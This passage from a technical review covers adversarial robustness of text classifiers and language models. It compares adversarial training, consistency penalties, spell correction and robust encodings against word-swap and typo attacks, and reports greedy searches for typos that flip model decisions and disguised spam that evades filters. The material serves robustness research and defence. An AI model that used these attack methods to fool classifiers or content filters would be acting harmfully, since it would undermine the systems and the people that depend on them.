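Adversarial training cut the success rate of the A2T attack by 35% to 83%. It was much less effective against TextFooler, although both attacks take their synonyms from word vectors. A2T can change at most 10% of the words and has strict similarity thresholds, while TextFooler's looser limits allow more damaging swaps.

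The experiments also show that testing an adversarially trained model only on attacks saved from an earlier model can make it look much more robust than it is. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler attacks that had fooled the ordinary BERT on IMDB, and the A2T-trained BERT classified 94% of them correctly. But when they ran a new TextFooler search against the trained model, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time.

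After A2T training, attacks that altered the words caused smaller changes in $C$, BERT's vector for the whole text, which it uses to compute the label.

### Shifting the word vectors

A word's vector, unlike the word itself, can change by small amounts. Adversarial training can therefore use projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from image recognition, to perturb the vectors directly. The perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to any real sentence, but examples used to improve a classifier don't need to be readable.

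*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used version of this. It processes each batch of training texts, with word vectors $X$, as follows.

1. Add a small random shift $\delta$ to the vectors.
2. Run the classifier on $X + \delta$ and compute two gradients of the loss, one for the classifier's weights and one for $\delta$. Save the first.
3. Move $\delta$ a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If $\delta$ is now longer than a limit $\epsilon$, shrink it back to that length:

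$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right), \qquad g = \nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big)$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ saved gradients, then update the weights once with their average.

Standard PGD training uses only the final $\delta$ to update the weights. FreeLB also uses the gradients from the earlier steps, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, so the classifier learns from $K$ shifted copies of each text. FreeLB still needs $K$ forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

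With FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues aimed more to improve clean accuracy than to protect against attacks. FreeLB raised the average GLUE score of the smaller BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. BERT's score on CoLA, the grammaticality task, rose from 52.1 to 54.5. The CoLA result is reassuring because a classifier that had become insensitive to small grammatical differences would have done worse on that task.

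Zhu and colleagues call their attacker strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can change word vectors in ways that match no real word. This is true only if it can also make every change that a real word swap makes, and swapping one word for another can move a vector much further than a small limit $\epsilon$ allows. Li, Xu and colleagues found that loosening this limit helped a FreeLB-trained BERT withstand TextFooler attacks on AG News. It scored 30.5% with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 45.8% with $\epsilon = 1$, which is large enough that the limit has no effect.

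Their own version, FreeLB++, drops the limit and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Accuracy under TextFooler attack reached 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB, closing 43% of the gap on both datasets, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Under BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model, however, FreeLB++ scored 41.8% on AG News, below ordinary FreeLB's 43.9%.

### Consistency training

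The methods above train the classifier to give an altered text its correct label. Consistency training adds a penalty for giving two versions of a text different outputs. In Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning, a 2024 method for language models that *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) summarises, the model trains on a clean request together with a version containing synonyms, similar-sounding words or a paraphrase. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) gives the loss, which in simplified form is

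$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{perturbed}} + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{JS}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the two versions. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities for the clean version, $p$, and for the perturbed one, $q$. It equals $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert m)$, where $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ match. For the restaurant complaint, $p$ is 94% negative and 6% positive, $q$ is 44% negative and 56% positive, and the divergence is 0.16.

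The penalty would also be zero if the classifier were wrongly 90% sure that both versions were positive. It needs no labels, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes this in its definition of consistency training. Developers can therefore use unlabelled text, but only the loss terms that use labels push the classifier towards the right answer. If a perturbation has changed the correct label, the penalty trains the classifier to keep the old one, which Chen and colleagues call being obstinate.

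Results from 2026 are mixed. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on separating formal logic from content. The system scored 57.53 with either FreeLB or a consistency penalty, and its developers chose the penalty for their larger model because FreeLB took too long. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), a consistency penalty made training on a dataset of user requests take 3.4 times as long without improving accuracy, which went from 91.56% to 90.92%, a change within the noise. The penalty may have added little because the classifier's training already pulled texts with the same label together.

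### The 2022 comparison

In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022), Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues trained BERT in seven ways on Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB, then tested each model against TextFooler, A2T and two other word-swapping attacks. The table gives the average success rate of the four attacks, clean accuracy, and training time on IMDB. Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back. SSMBA hides some words and uses a language model to fill the gaps. The consistency method is a PGD attack on the word vectors that searches for the largest change in the model's output.

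| Training | Attack success, Rotten Tomatoes | Attack success, IMDB | Clean, Rotten Tomatoes | Clean, IMDB | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 79 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 93.4 | 211 |
| SSMBA | 60.3 | 61.0 | 85.2 | 93.5 | 113 |
| A2T | 56.1 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 92.6 | 1,601 |
| A2T, words from a language model | 57.2 | 49.2 | 83.9 | 92.7 | 1,494 |
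| BERT-Attack | 56.1 | 52.6 | 84.6 | 92.6 | 1,495 |
| PGD on word vectors | 60.5 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 158 |
| Consistency on word vectors | 61.5 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 93.2 | 163 |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on word swaps found by search gives more robustness than ordinary augmentation. Their averages only weakly support this. Back-translation, which involves no search, had by far the lowest attack success rate on IMDB and came within half a point of the best on Rotten Tomatoes, in about an eighth of A2T's training time. The researchers suggest that long reviews give back-translation more room to produce varied examples.

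Training on altered word vectors gave little or no protection in Altinisik and colleagues' study, whereas Li, Xu and colleagues found that it helped on both of their datasets. One plausible reason is the size of the shifts, which Altinisik and colleagues limited to a length of 0.003. The two studies of A2T also disagree. Yoo and Qi found that it cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB from 85.0% to 66.0%, while Altinisik and colleagues found that the rate rose from 80.6% to 86.5%. Altinisik and colleagues used the published settings, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

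### When does clean accuracy rise, and when does it fall?

The studies also differ on clean accuracy. A2T raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB by 0.5 points in Yoo and Qi's experiments and lowered it by 0.9 in the 2022 comparison. With 25,000 test reviews, the sampling error is only about 0.15 points, so the choice of test reviews probably doesn't explain either change, though accuracy also varies between training runs. On Rotten Tomatoes, with about 1,000 test reviews, the sampling error is over a point, so a gain of 0.2 points is well within that error.

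In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, by as much as 10 to 15 points on standard datasets according to Zhu and colleagues. On text, training with small shifts to the word vectors tends to raise accuracy slightly. The most likely explanation is that these shifts don't change the correct label but stop the classifier from relying too heavily on the exact training sentences.

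Accuracy falls when the altered texts have the wrong labels. Yoo and Qi also tried a variant of A2T in which a language model proposes the replacement words. These words fit the context but often change the meaning, for example by replacing "good" with "bad". With this variant, BERT's clean accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 0.5 points on Yelp and 2.4 on SNLI. Standard A2T lowered clean accuracy only on SNLI, the one dataset of the four where labels depend on fine details of meaning. Li, Cohn and Baldwin similarly found in 2017 that accuracy on film reviews fell by 4.2 points when they swapped words at the highest rate, using a list of synonyms that suited their texts badly.

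The strength of adversarial training also matters. As Li, Xu and colleagues increased the number of steps in FreeLB++, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 30, and each declined after its peak. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes the same difficulty with penalties such as the one in consistency training, where too strong a penalty harms clean accuracy and too weak a penalty barely helps.

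More recently, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained models that score texts, such as search rankers, where an attack succeeds by raising the score of a bad text. At medium strength, none of their training methods raised the loss on clean text, and most lowered it. But they had tried to choose the medium strength that minimized this loss, so the result shows only that some strength is harmless. On reward models, which score chatbot answers, training on random typos and word shuffles cut the success rate of attacks that search for such edits from 93% to 67%. A consistency penalty on paraphrases barely changed that rate, but they did not test whether it helped against paraphrases.

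### Why word swaps leave grammar open

Nearly all of these robustness figures come from attacks that replace words one at a time, which keeps the number and order of words fixed. "The waiters always bring the wrong order" has seven words, its passive version has nine, and its African American English version, with "be bringing", has eight, so one-for-one swaps can't produce either variant. A2T also requires each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original, to keep the sentence fluent. It is therefore designed to leave the grammar unchanged, and a classifier that resists it has been trained on unusual vocabulary in normal sentences.

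Shifting the word vectors has a similar limit. It changes the vector at each position but cannot add a word. It also cannot move a phrase to the front, because that changes many positions at once, by far more than a small $\epsilon$ permits. A developer also can't focus FreeLB on verb endings, because the gradient determines the direction of each shift.

Random augmentation, a single search and a repeated search are more flexible because they edit text and can use any list of changes. A developer can replace the synonyms with missing articles, wrong verb endings or reordered clauses, as long as a program can generate these changes and they don't change the correct label.

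## How much do typos lower accuracy?

Most of the recent classifiers discussed below lose 1 to 10 points of accuracy when ordinary typos appear in short texts. The loss depends most on which word contains the typo, but also on the model and the task.

### What a typo does to a word

A subword tokeniser's vocabulary depends on how often strings occurred in its training text. Most typos don't have their own token, but *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that "teh" may have one if the training text came from the web and contained it often enough.

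In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) changed "inspire" to "inspird" in a film review. BERT's tokeniser splits the misspelling into "ins", "pi" and "rd". BERT learned a vector for each piece from other words that contain it, most of them unrelated to inspiration. The layers above have to combine these vectors and the neighbouring words into a representation close to the one "inspire" would have produced.

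A typo can split a word into pieces so rare that a model has barely learned them. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which can split into "ass" and the rare token "sembly". Other typos do little damage. "Robustness" is normally split into "robust" and "ness", and an extra "s" at the end only adds a third piece. Sun and colleagues found that extra letters harmed BERT least and wrong keys harmed it most.

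Context can often supply the missing word. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, tested BERT on words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". They hid one such word in each of 2.55 million sentences, and BERT gave the highest probability to the right candidate 96.6% of the time. This was easier than reading real typos, because the rest of the sentence was clean and BERT only had to choose from a short list. Context is also least useful for the words that matter most to a classifier. In "The waiters always bring the ___ order", the missing word could be "wrong" or "right", and the sentiment depends on which it is.

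It is less clear how much of the harm comes from the splitting itself. According to *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), language models generally do better on inputs in which every word is a single token, but words that split are also rarer, so inputs containing them may be harder for other reasons. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes a cleaner test, which changes the tokenisation but not the text. Splitting Chinese text into single characters lowered the scores of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, by only about 3% on two tasks, though a Chinese character usually carries meaning, unlike a fragment such as "rd". Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenisers. Some were much more robust to altered text than others, so the choice of tokeniser does matter, and the pattern held across model sizes.

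### Why the place matters more than the number

Sun and colleagues tested how BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from SST-2 depends on which words contain typos. They ranked the words by the gradient of the loss, as A2T does, and then put typos into the most informative words, the least informative words, or random words. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Typos allowed | Most informative words | Least informative words | Random words |
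|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 83.9 | 39.3 |

One typo in the most informative word lowered accuracy by 24 points, while ten typos in the least informative words lowered it by 9. The number of typos still matters, mainly because each one is another chance to hit an important word. "The waiters always bring the wrong order" has seven words, and its sentiment depends mostly on "wrong". A typo in one random word has a 1 in 7 chance of hitting "wrong", and typos in three different random words have a 3 in 7 chance.

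The column for random words overstates how much ordinary typos lower accuracy, because it isn't an average-case test. After choosing a word, the program tries several typos in it and stops as soon as one changes the label, which is how accuracy could fall to 39.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) presents a substantial drop from typos in random words as a stronger result than Sun and colleagues' finding about informative words. The two findings are compatible, since random typos sometimes fall in informative words.

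People are less likely to notice the typos that mislead BERT than those that don't. Sun and colleagues gave ten readers three seconds per sentence to spot mistakes. With five typos per sentence, readers noticed something wrong in about 19 of 100 sentences when the typos were in informative words, compared with 41 when they were in uninformative ones. The typo in "Ut's a charming and often affecting journey" is obvious, but it doesn't change BERT's prediction. Someone proofreading in a hurry may therefore miss the typos that mislead BERT while fixing others that have no effect on it.

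Long texts may give some protection, as the small loss from inflection changes on IMDB's film reviews suggested. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a 2007 experiment in which older classifiers that ignore word order sorted news articles and newsgroup posts by topic. Typos in up to 40% of the words harmed the classifiers less than the researchers expected. In a seven-word request to a voice assistant, a classifier has far fewer correctly spelled words to rely on.

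### Forty-one models on short requests

The broadest recent test of prompted LLMs is *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026). It tested 41 models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters on intent classification, which means deciding what a user wants from a message such as "set an alarm for 7am". Ganesh et al. took 500 requests from MASSIVE, a dataset of voice-assistant commands with 60 possible intents, and altered each in four ways without looking at the models' answers. Their conclusions concern the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text.

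Typos lowered accuracy the most, though the size of the drop varied widely. The table lists the published drops for the four models that Ganesh and colleagues single out, followed by the accuracy each drop implies.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Published loss | Loss in points | Accuracy with typos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 59.8 |
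| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 25.9 | 13.4 | 38.4 |

Ganesh and colleagues describe their accuracy losses as percentage points, but this is almost certainly a mistake. With 500 requests, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.2 points, so a loss of 1.3 points is impossible. All four figures fit relative drops instead. Qwen2.5-7B got 312 clean requests right, and 4 fewer is a drop of 1.3%. Qwen2-7B got 359 right, and 42 fewer is a drop of 11.7%. The last two columns of the table treat the figures as relative drops.

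The paper's main conclusion about robustness is that clean accuracy does not predict it. Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy but lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B. Ganesh and colleagues therefore recommend Qwen2.5-7B where users make many typos, but the table doesn't support that advice, because the two models did about equally well on misspelt requests. Qwen2-7B scored 63.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.6%, each with a sampling error of about 2 points. Even if the published losses really were percentage points, the scores would be 60.1% and 61.1%.

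The individual losses are also uncertain. Ganesh and colleagues used a single random set of typos and do not state how many they inserted. The test's limit of 20 output tokens may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost so much accuracy. This model writes out its reasoning before answering, and a smaller model of the same kind scored zero on clean text because its reasoning used up all 20 tokens.

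The other three changes affected accuracy much less. Swapping two neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2% on average and 6.4% at most, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Putting everything in lower case changed no model's accuracy, but *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) notes that MASSIVE is already in lower case. The "perturbed" requests were identical to the originals, so the test did not measure how models handle missing capitals. It therefore doesn't support Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that lower case is not a problem for this task.

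These losses are mostly smaller than those in the NL-Augmenter experiments, where character changes lowered the accuracy of older encoders by 12.5 to 31 points. However, the tasks and the typos differ too much for this comparison to measure progress.

### Other tasks and other languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a typo generator for 12 languages designed to imitate real typing more closely than simple random rules do. It alters longer words more often and usually places the mistake towards the middle or end. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. It leaves numbers unchanged because altering them could change the correct answer. Readers judged that 10 of 15 English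 sentences with MulTypo's errors looked natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 when the errors were generated without regard to the keyboard.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They put typos into 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. At 10%, the Qwen models' accuracy on NLI hardly changed. Typos lowered scores more on mathematical word problems. The Qwen models' average score on these fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at the 70% rate, and the instruction-tuned Gemma models' score fell from about 48 to 33 at the 40% rate. A word problem takes several steps, and misreading one word can make all the later steps wrong.

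Zhao and colleagues conclude that NLI is comparatively robust. That seems right for light noise, but their detailed results for one model, Gemma 3 4B, make it doubtful for heavy noise. The table shows that model's average scores in four languages with typos in 10% and then 70% of the words. One row uses changes from Wikipedia's edit history.

| Source of the typos | NLI | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
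| MulTypo | 55.8 → 43.2 | 53.8 → 38.8 |
| Wikipedia edits | 57.7 → 38.8 | 53.3 → 16.4 |
| Random, ignoring the keyboard | 56.3 → 40.7 | 46.9 → 12.0 |

MulTypo's errors lowered accuracy by similar amounts on NLI (12.6 points) and mathematics (15 points). But a model that guesses scores about 33% on NLI, which has three possible labels, and close to zero on math word problems. Gemma lost 56% of its above-chance accuracy on NLI and 28% on mathematics. With the Wikipedia edits, it lost 78% and 69%. Few people misspell 70% of their words, so the results for light noise matter more in practice. However, NLI scores can look stable partly because they start closer to the score from guessing.

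Accuracy in the table also depends heavily on the source of the typos. At the 70% rate, Gemma scored 38.8 on mathematics with MulTypo's errors and 16.4 with those from Wikipedia. Part of that gap arises because the Wikipedia collection includes some edits that replace a word with a different one. MulTypo's errors may also be easier for models to handle than those in real writing.

Larger models were not always more robust. With typos in 10% of the words, the smallest Gemma lost 9.9% of its average score over all tasks and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Training models to follow instructions and adding worked examples to the prompt both raised scores without making the models more robust.

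Typos generally lowered accuracy least in English. Qwen lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali, while OLMo lost 3.0% in English and 15.8% in Russian. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training text and to the models' familiarity with the Latin alphabet. Robustness is therefore likely to be lower in many other languages than in English tests.

### When software relies on the model's confidence

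A small loss of accuracy can still cause trouble if software acts on a classifier's confidence. Brom audited two "typed decision models", which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. Jev, from TypeSafe, is available only through a paid interface, while Laya has open weights and uses an encoder model. Brom, a mathematician at the Federal Institute of Brasília, wrote the audit alone and developed neither model, but publishes a recipe for fine-tuning Laya. That could be a reason to favour Laya, but Jev did better on noisy text.

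The audit also uses MASSIVE, in English and Portuguese, but with five options per request instead of 60, so the scores are much higher than in the 41-model study. Brom added random keyboard typos to 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, and also tried a mixture of typos, swapped words, missing punctuation and missing accents. On average, typos and the mixture lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points, depending on the condition, compared with 2.4 to 5.7 points for the fine-tuned Laya and 4.6 to 9.6 for the original Laya. Unlike in the comparison of the two Qwen models, the noise changed which model was better. The fine-tuned Laya was more accurate than Jev on clean English text, 97.3% to 96.1%, but Jev was ahead under the heaviest mixture, 94.3% to 91.6%.

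Brom then tested a common way of using such models. A developer who wants at least 95% of the automatic decisions to be right sets the software to accept a decision only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and to send the rest to a person. The developer picks the threshold on a sample of labelled requests. Brom picked thresholds on many samples of clean text and counted a threshold as failing if fewer than 95% of the accepted decisions were right. On clean requests, the thresholds for Jev and the fine-tuned Laya almost never failed. On noisy requests, Jev's thresholds failed unacceptably often (for more than 5% of samples) in 9 of 12 conditions, with failure rates of 13% to 81%. The fine-tuned Laya's thresholds failed unacceptably often in 11 of 12 conditions, for almost every sample.

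Those failure rates show how often a threshold missed the target, not by how much. Jev was right on 96.1% of the clean English requests, so a threshold set for 95% accuracy accepted more than 99% of them and left a margin of about one point. A mixture with typos in 10% of the words lowered Jev's overall accuracy to 94.8%, and its thresholds then failed for 75% of the samples. The accepted decisions probably missed the target by a few tenths of a point. This would matter to a developer who has guaranteed a customer 95% accuracy, but it does not mean that Jev's confident answers became unreliable in general. Choosing the threshold on text that contains typos, as Brom recommends, would avoid the problem if the sample resembles what users send.

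Typos chosen to cause errors harmed the fine-tuned Laya more than random typos did. Brom used a greedy search to find harmful typos for this model. One typo changed 27.5% of 200 Portuguese decisions, and three changed 77.5%. Random typos in 10% of the words, or less than one per request on average, had lowered the same model's accuracy by 2.9 points. The decisions that changed had a median probability of 0.9999 before the attack, so high confidence did not protect them. In one English example, changing "open temperature" to "open temprature" switched the decision from a weather query to playing music. Brom did not run this search on Jev.

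### Typos in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts and asked GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med for advice. The messages came from a set of cancer cases and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. A smaller Llama model then labeled whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

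These models can give different advice when they receive the same message twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues measured how much more often the advice changed after an edit than after simply asking again. With typos, the advice on managing at home changed 7.0 percentage points more often, and the advice on seeing a clinician 3.1 points more often. Much of this was instability, with changes in both directions. The share of cases in which a model wrongly switched to advising a patient to manage at home rose by 1.8 points. Models did not wrongly drop the advice to see a clinician significantly more often.

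Rewriting the message in more dramatic language was more disruptive than adding typos. It changed the advice on managing at home 12.9 percentage points more often than sending the same message again did. Putting the message in lower case changed the advice 6.0 points more often. These results depend on whether the smaller Llama model classified the replies correctly, though the researchers checked its work by hand. They had clinicians' answers for only part of the data.

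In a separate test, models diagnosed 1,333 written medical cases, presented either whole or as conversations with a simulated patient. Typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format. But all seven edits in this test, including changing the patient's gender where it was medically irrelevant, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The loss therefore seems to have little to do with misspelling in particular. Converting the text to lower case alone lowered accuracy by 6.3 to 7.7 points, an effect the 41-model study could not have found.

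## Is it better to train on typos, correct them or encode text differently?

Correcting text or encoding it differently protects a classifier far better than training on typos does when an attacker chooses the typos. The differences are much smaller for ordinary typos, and how much each method reduces accuracy on clean text matters more.

### Correcting the words first

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) compared training on typos with correcting them under the same attack. The attacker makes one or two edits to a short film review by swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with a neighbouring key. It cannot change the first or last letter of a word, very common words, or words shorter than four letters. For one edit, the attack tries every permitted change until one changes the classifier's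 prediction. For two, it uses a greedy search. The original sentiment label still fit 48 of 50 reviews after successful attacks, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on typos in two ways. For data augmentation, they doubled the training set by adding randomly misspelt reviews. For adversarial training, they added misspelt reviews that fooled the current model, and repeated this with each updated model until accuracy under attack stopped improving.

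Their own remedy leaves BERT unchanged and puts a word recogniser in front of it, a small network that takes in the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. The recogniser represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so swapping inner letters, as in "wrnog" for "wrong", has no effect. It was trained on film reviews with artificial typos and has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. For any other word, it can keep the original text, use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or substitute the neutral word "a".

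The table shows accuracy in percent. The spell checker is After the Deadline, an open-source program that takes context into account.

| Model | Clean | One edit | Two edits | Share of the gap closed, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | |
| With data augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 | −11% |
| With adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | 3% |
| With spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 48% |
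| With recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 50% |
| With recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 61% |
| With recogniser, "a" for unknown words | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66% |

Adversarial training had almost no effect, and data augmentation made performance worse. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the trained models fitted the misspelt training reviews well but failed on attacks against new words. This is unsurprising because BERT splits words into fragments, and learning to handle the fragments of "birng" teaches it little about those of "wrnog". The recogniser also gets much more direct feedback, because its training supplies the right word for every typo, while the classifier's training supplies only "positive" or "negative" for the whole review.

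### Why better word recognition can give less robustness

The version of the recogniser that made slightly more mistakes protected BERT better. The recogniser got 10.2% of words wrong when it left unknown words unchanged and 10.6% wrong when it replaced them with "a". But BERT was 7 points more accurate with the "a" version under one edit, and 9.5 points more accurate under two.

Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. Let $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ be the versions of a sentence $s$ that the attacker can produce, $W$ the recogniser, and $V$ the step that turns its output into the classifier's input. Then

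$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of different inputs among } V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))}{n}\right]$$

If 100 possible typos lead to 30 different inputs for BERT, the sensitivity is 30%, and the attacker has 30 chances to find an input that BERT gets wrong. Leaving unknown words unchanged gives a sensitivity of 30.3%, because each odd spelling produces a different input. Replacing every unknown word with "a" makes those inputs identical and lowers the sensitivity to 11.3%.

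The second recogniser is weaker evidence for the same point. It had the lowest error rate, 6.9%, but finished two points behind the version that wrote "a", and that gap could be chance. Under this mixed attack, every model with a recogniser scored a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 reviews and had a sampling error of about 3 points.

Sensitivity also helps to explain why BERT did worse under attack than an older network that treats each word as a unit. One edit lowered the older network's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%, and BERT's to 45.8%. The older network reads most typos as the same "unknown word" symbol, whereas BERT splits them into different fragments, which gives the attacker more ways to change its input.

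Discarding unknown words lowers accuracy when those words matter. On a task that asks whether two news sentences mean the same thing, replacing unknown words with "a" lowered accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser overwrote correctly spelt names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not lower clean accuracy on this task, and accuracy after two edits was 81.5%, compared with 31.0% for BERT alone.

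### One code for words that typos can confuse

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) went much further in reducing the number of distinct inputs. Its attacker may make one edit in every word, again leaving the first and last letters unchanged. "The movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 possible versions, and an average SST-2 sentence has about $10^{97}$.

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent English words and link any two that a single typo can turn into the same string. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so they get a link.
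2. Sort the words into groups, and give each group one code. The code is the group's most frequent word, so that BERT still receives ordinary English.
3. Give a misspelling the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. A string that matches nothing becomes a marker for a hidden word.
4. Fine-tune BERT on the encoded texts, and encode every new text in the same way.

The simplest grouping puts all linked words together, including words connected only through a chain of others. It is very stable but loses a lot of information. In the restaurant complaint, "bring" differs from "being" by one inner letter, and so does "order" from "older". Each pair shares a code, so the classifier cannot tell the two words apart.

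Jones and colleagues therefore also built groups that balance two aims. Stability is high when the typos of a word lead to few different codes, and fidelity is high when frequent words keep codes of their own:

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)|, \qquad \text{Fid} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of word $w_i$, and $|B(w_i)|$ is the number of codes its typos can lead to. The vector $v_i$ represents the word, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the frequency-weighted average vector of its group. The algorithm starts with each word in its own group, repeatedly merges the pair of groups that most improves $\gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$, and stops when no merger helps. The team set $\gamma$ to 0.3, which gave the best robust accuracy on the SST-2 development set.

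The guarantee is possible because a sentence's many misspelt versions are encoded as only a few different texts, and for 66% of SST-2 sentences as just one. A program can therefore run the classifier on every encoded text. If the label is right each time, no combination of permitted typos can make the classifier get that sentence wrong. For ordinary BERT there are too many misspelt versions to check, so Jones and colleagues attacked the other models with a limited search, which may overstate their accuracy but can't understate it. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean text and under attack.

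| Model | Average of six GLUE tasks | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 → 6.6 | 93.8 → 8.7 | 84.6 → 0.7 |
| With data augmentation | 83.1 → 12.2 | 92.2 → 17.1 | 83.0 → 15.4 |
| With Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 78.2 → 35.3 | 89.6 → 53.2 | 75.9 → 23.0 |
| With robust encodings | 76.1 → 71.3 | 83.1 → 80.7 | 69.1 → 62.8 |

On average, the encodings close 81% of the gap, the recogniser 36% and data augmentation 7%. The recogniser did much worse here than in its own paper because the attacker can now damage every word, leaving little clean context for working out the intended words.

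The encodings lower accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points on average, and by 15.5 on MNLI, where the difference between two similar words is more likely to decide the answer. If the average figures held in practice, the encodings would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 13% of incoming texts were under this kind of attack. Ordinary typos reduce accuracy far less than these attacks do. In a 2026 test described below, plain BERT scored 84.2% on SST-2 with random typos in a fifth of the words, higher than the encoded model's score on clean text.

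*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) also finds that both defences, the recogniser and the encodings, hold up only when attackers keep to the original limits on which letters and words can change. A spammer has no reason to respect those limits, so a filter's developers may need a broader defence, such as several classifiers that vote.

Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, studied that kind of opponent, people who beg for likes on Facebook and disguise the request, as in "P.l.e.a.s.e l.i.k.e". Their method uses rules to remove such padding, then gives words with similar spellings similar vectors instead of one shared code. Disguising the posts lowered the classifier's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random begging post above a random ordinary one) only from 0.70 to 0.67. With vectors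 built from short letter sequences, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The new method therefore scored 0.03 higher on disguised posts but 0.06 lower on undisguised ones, so it is a good choice only where most posts are disguised.

### Bytes instead of subwords

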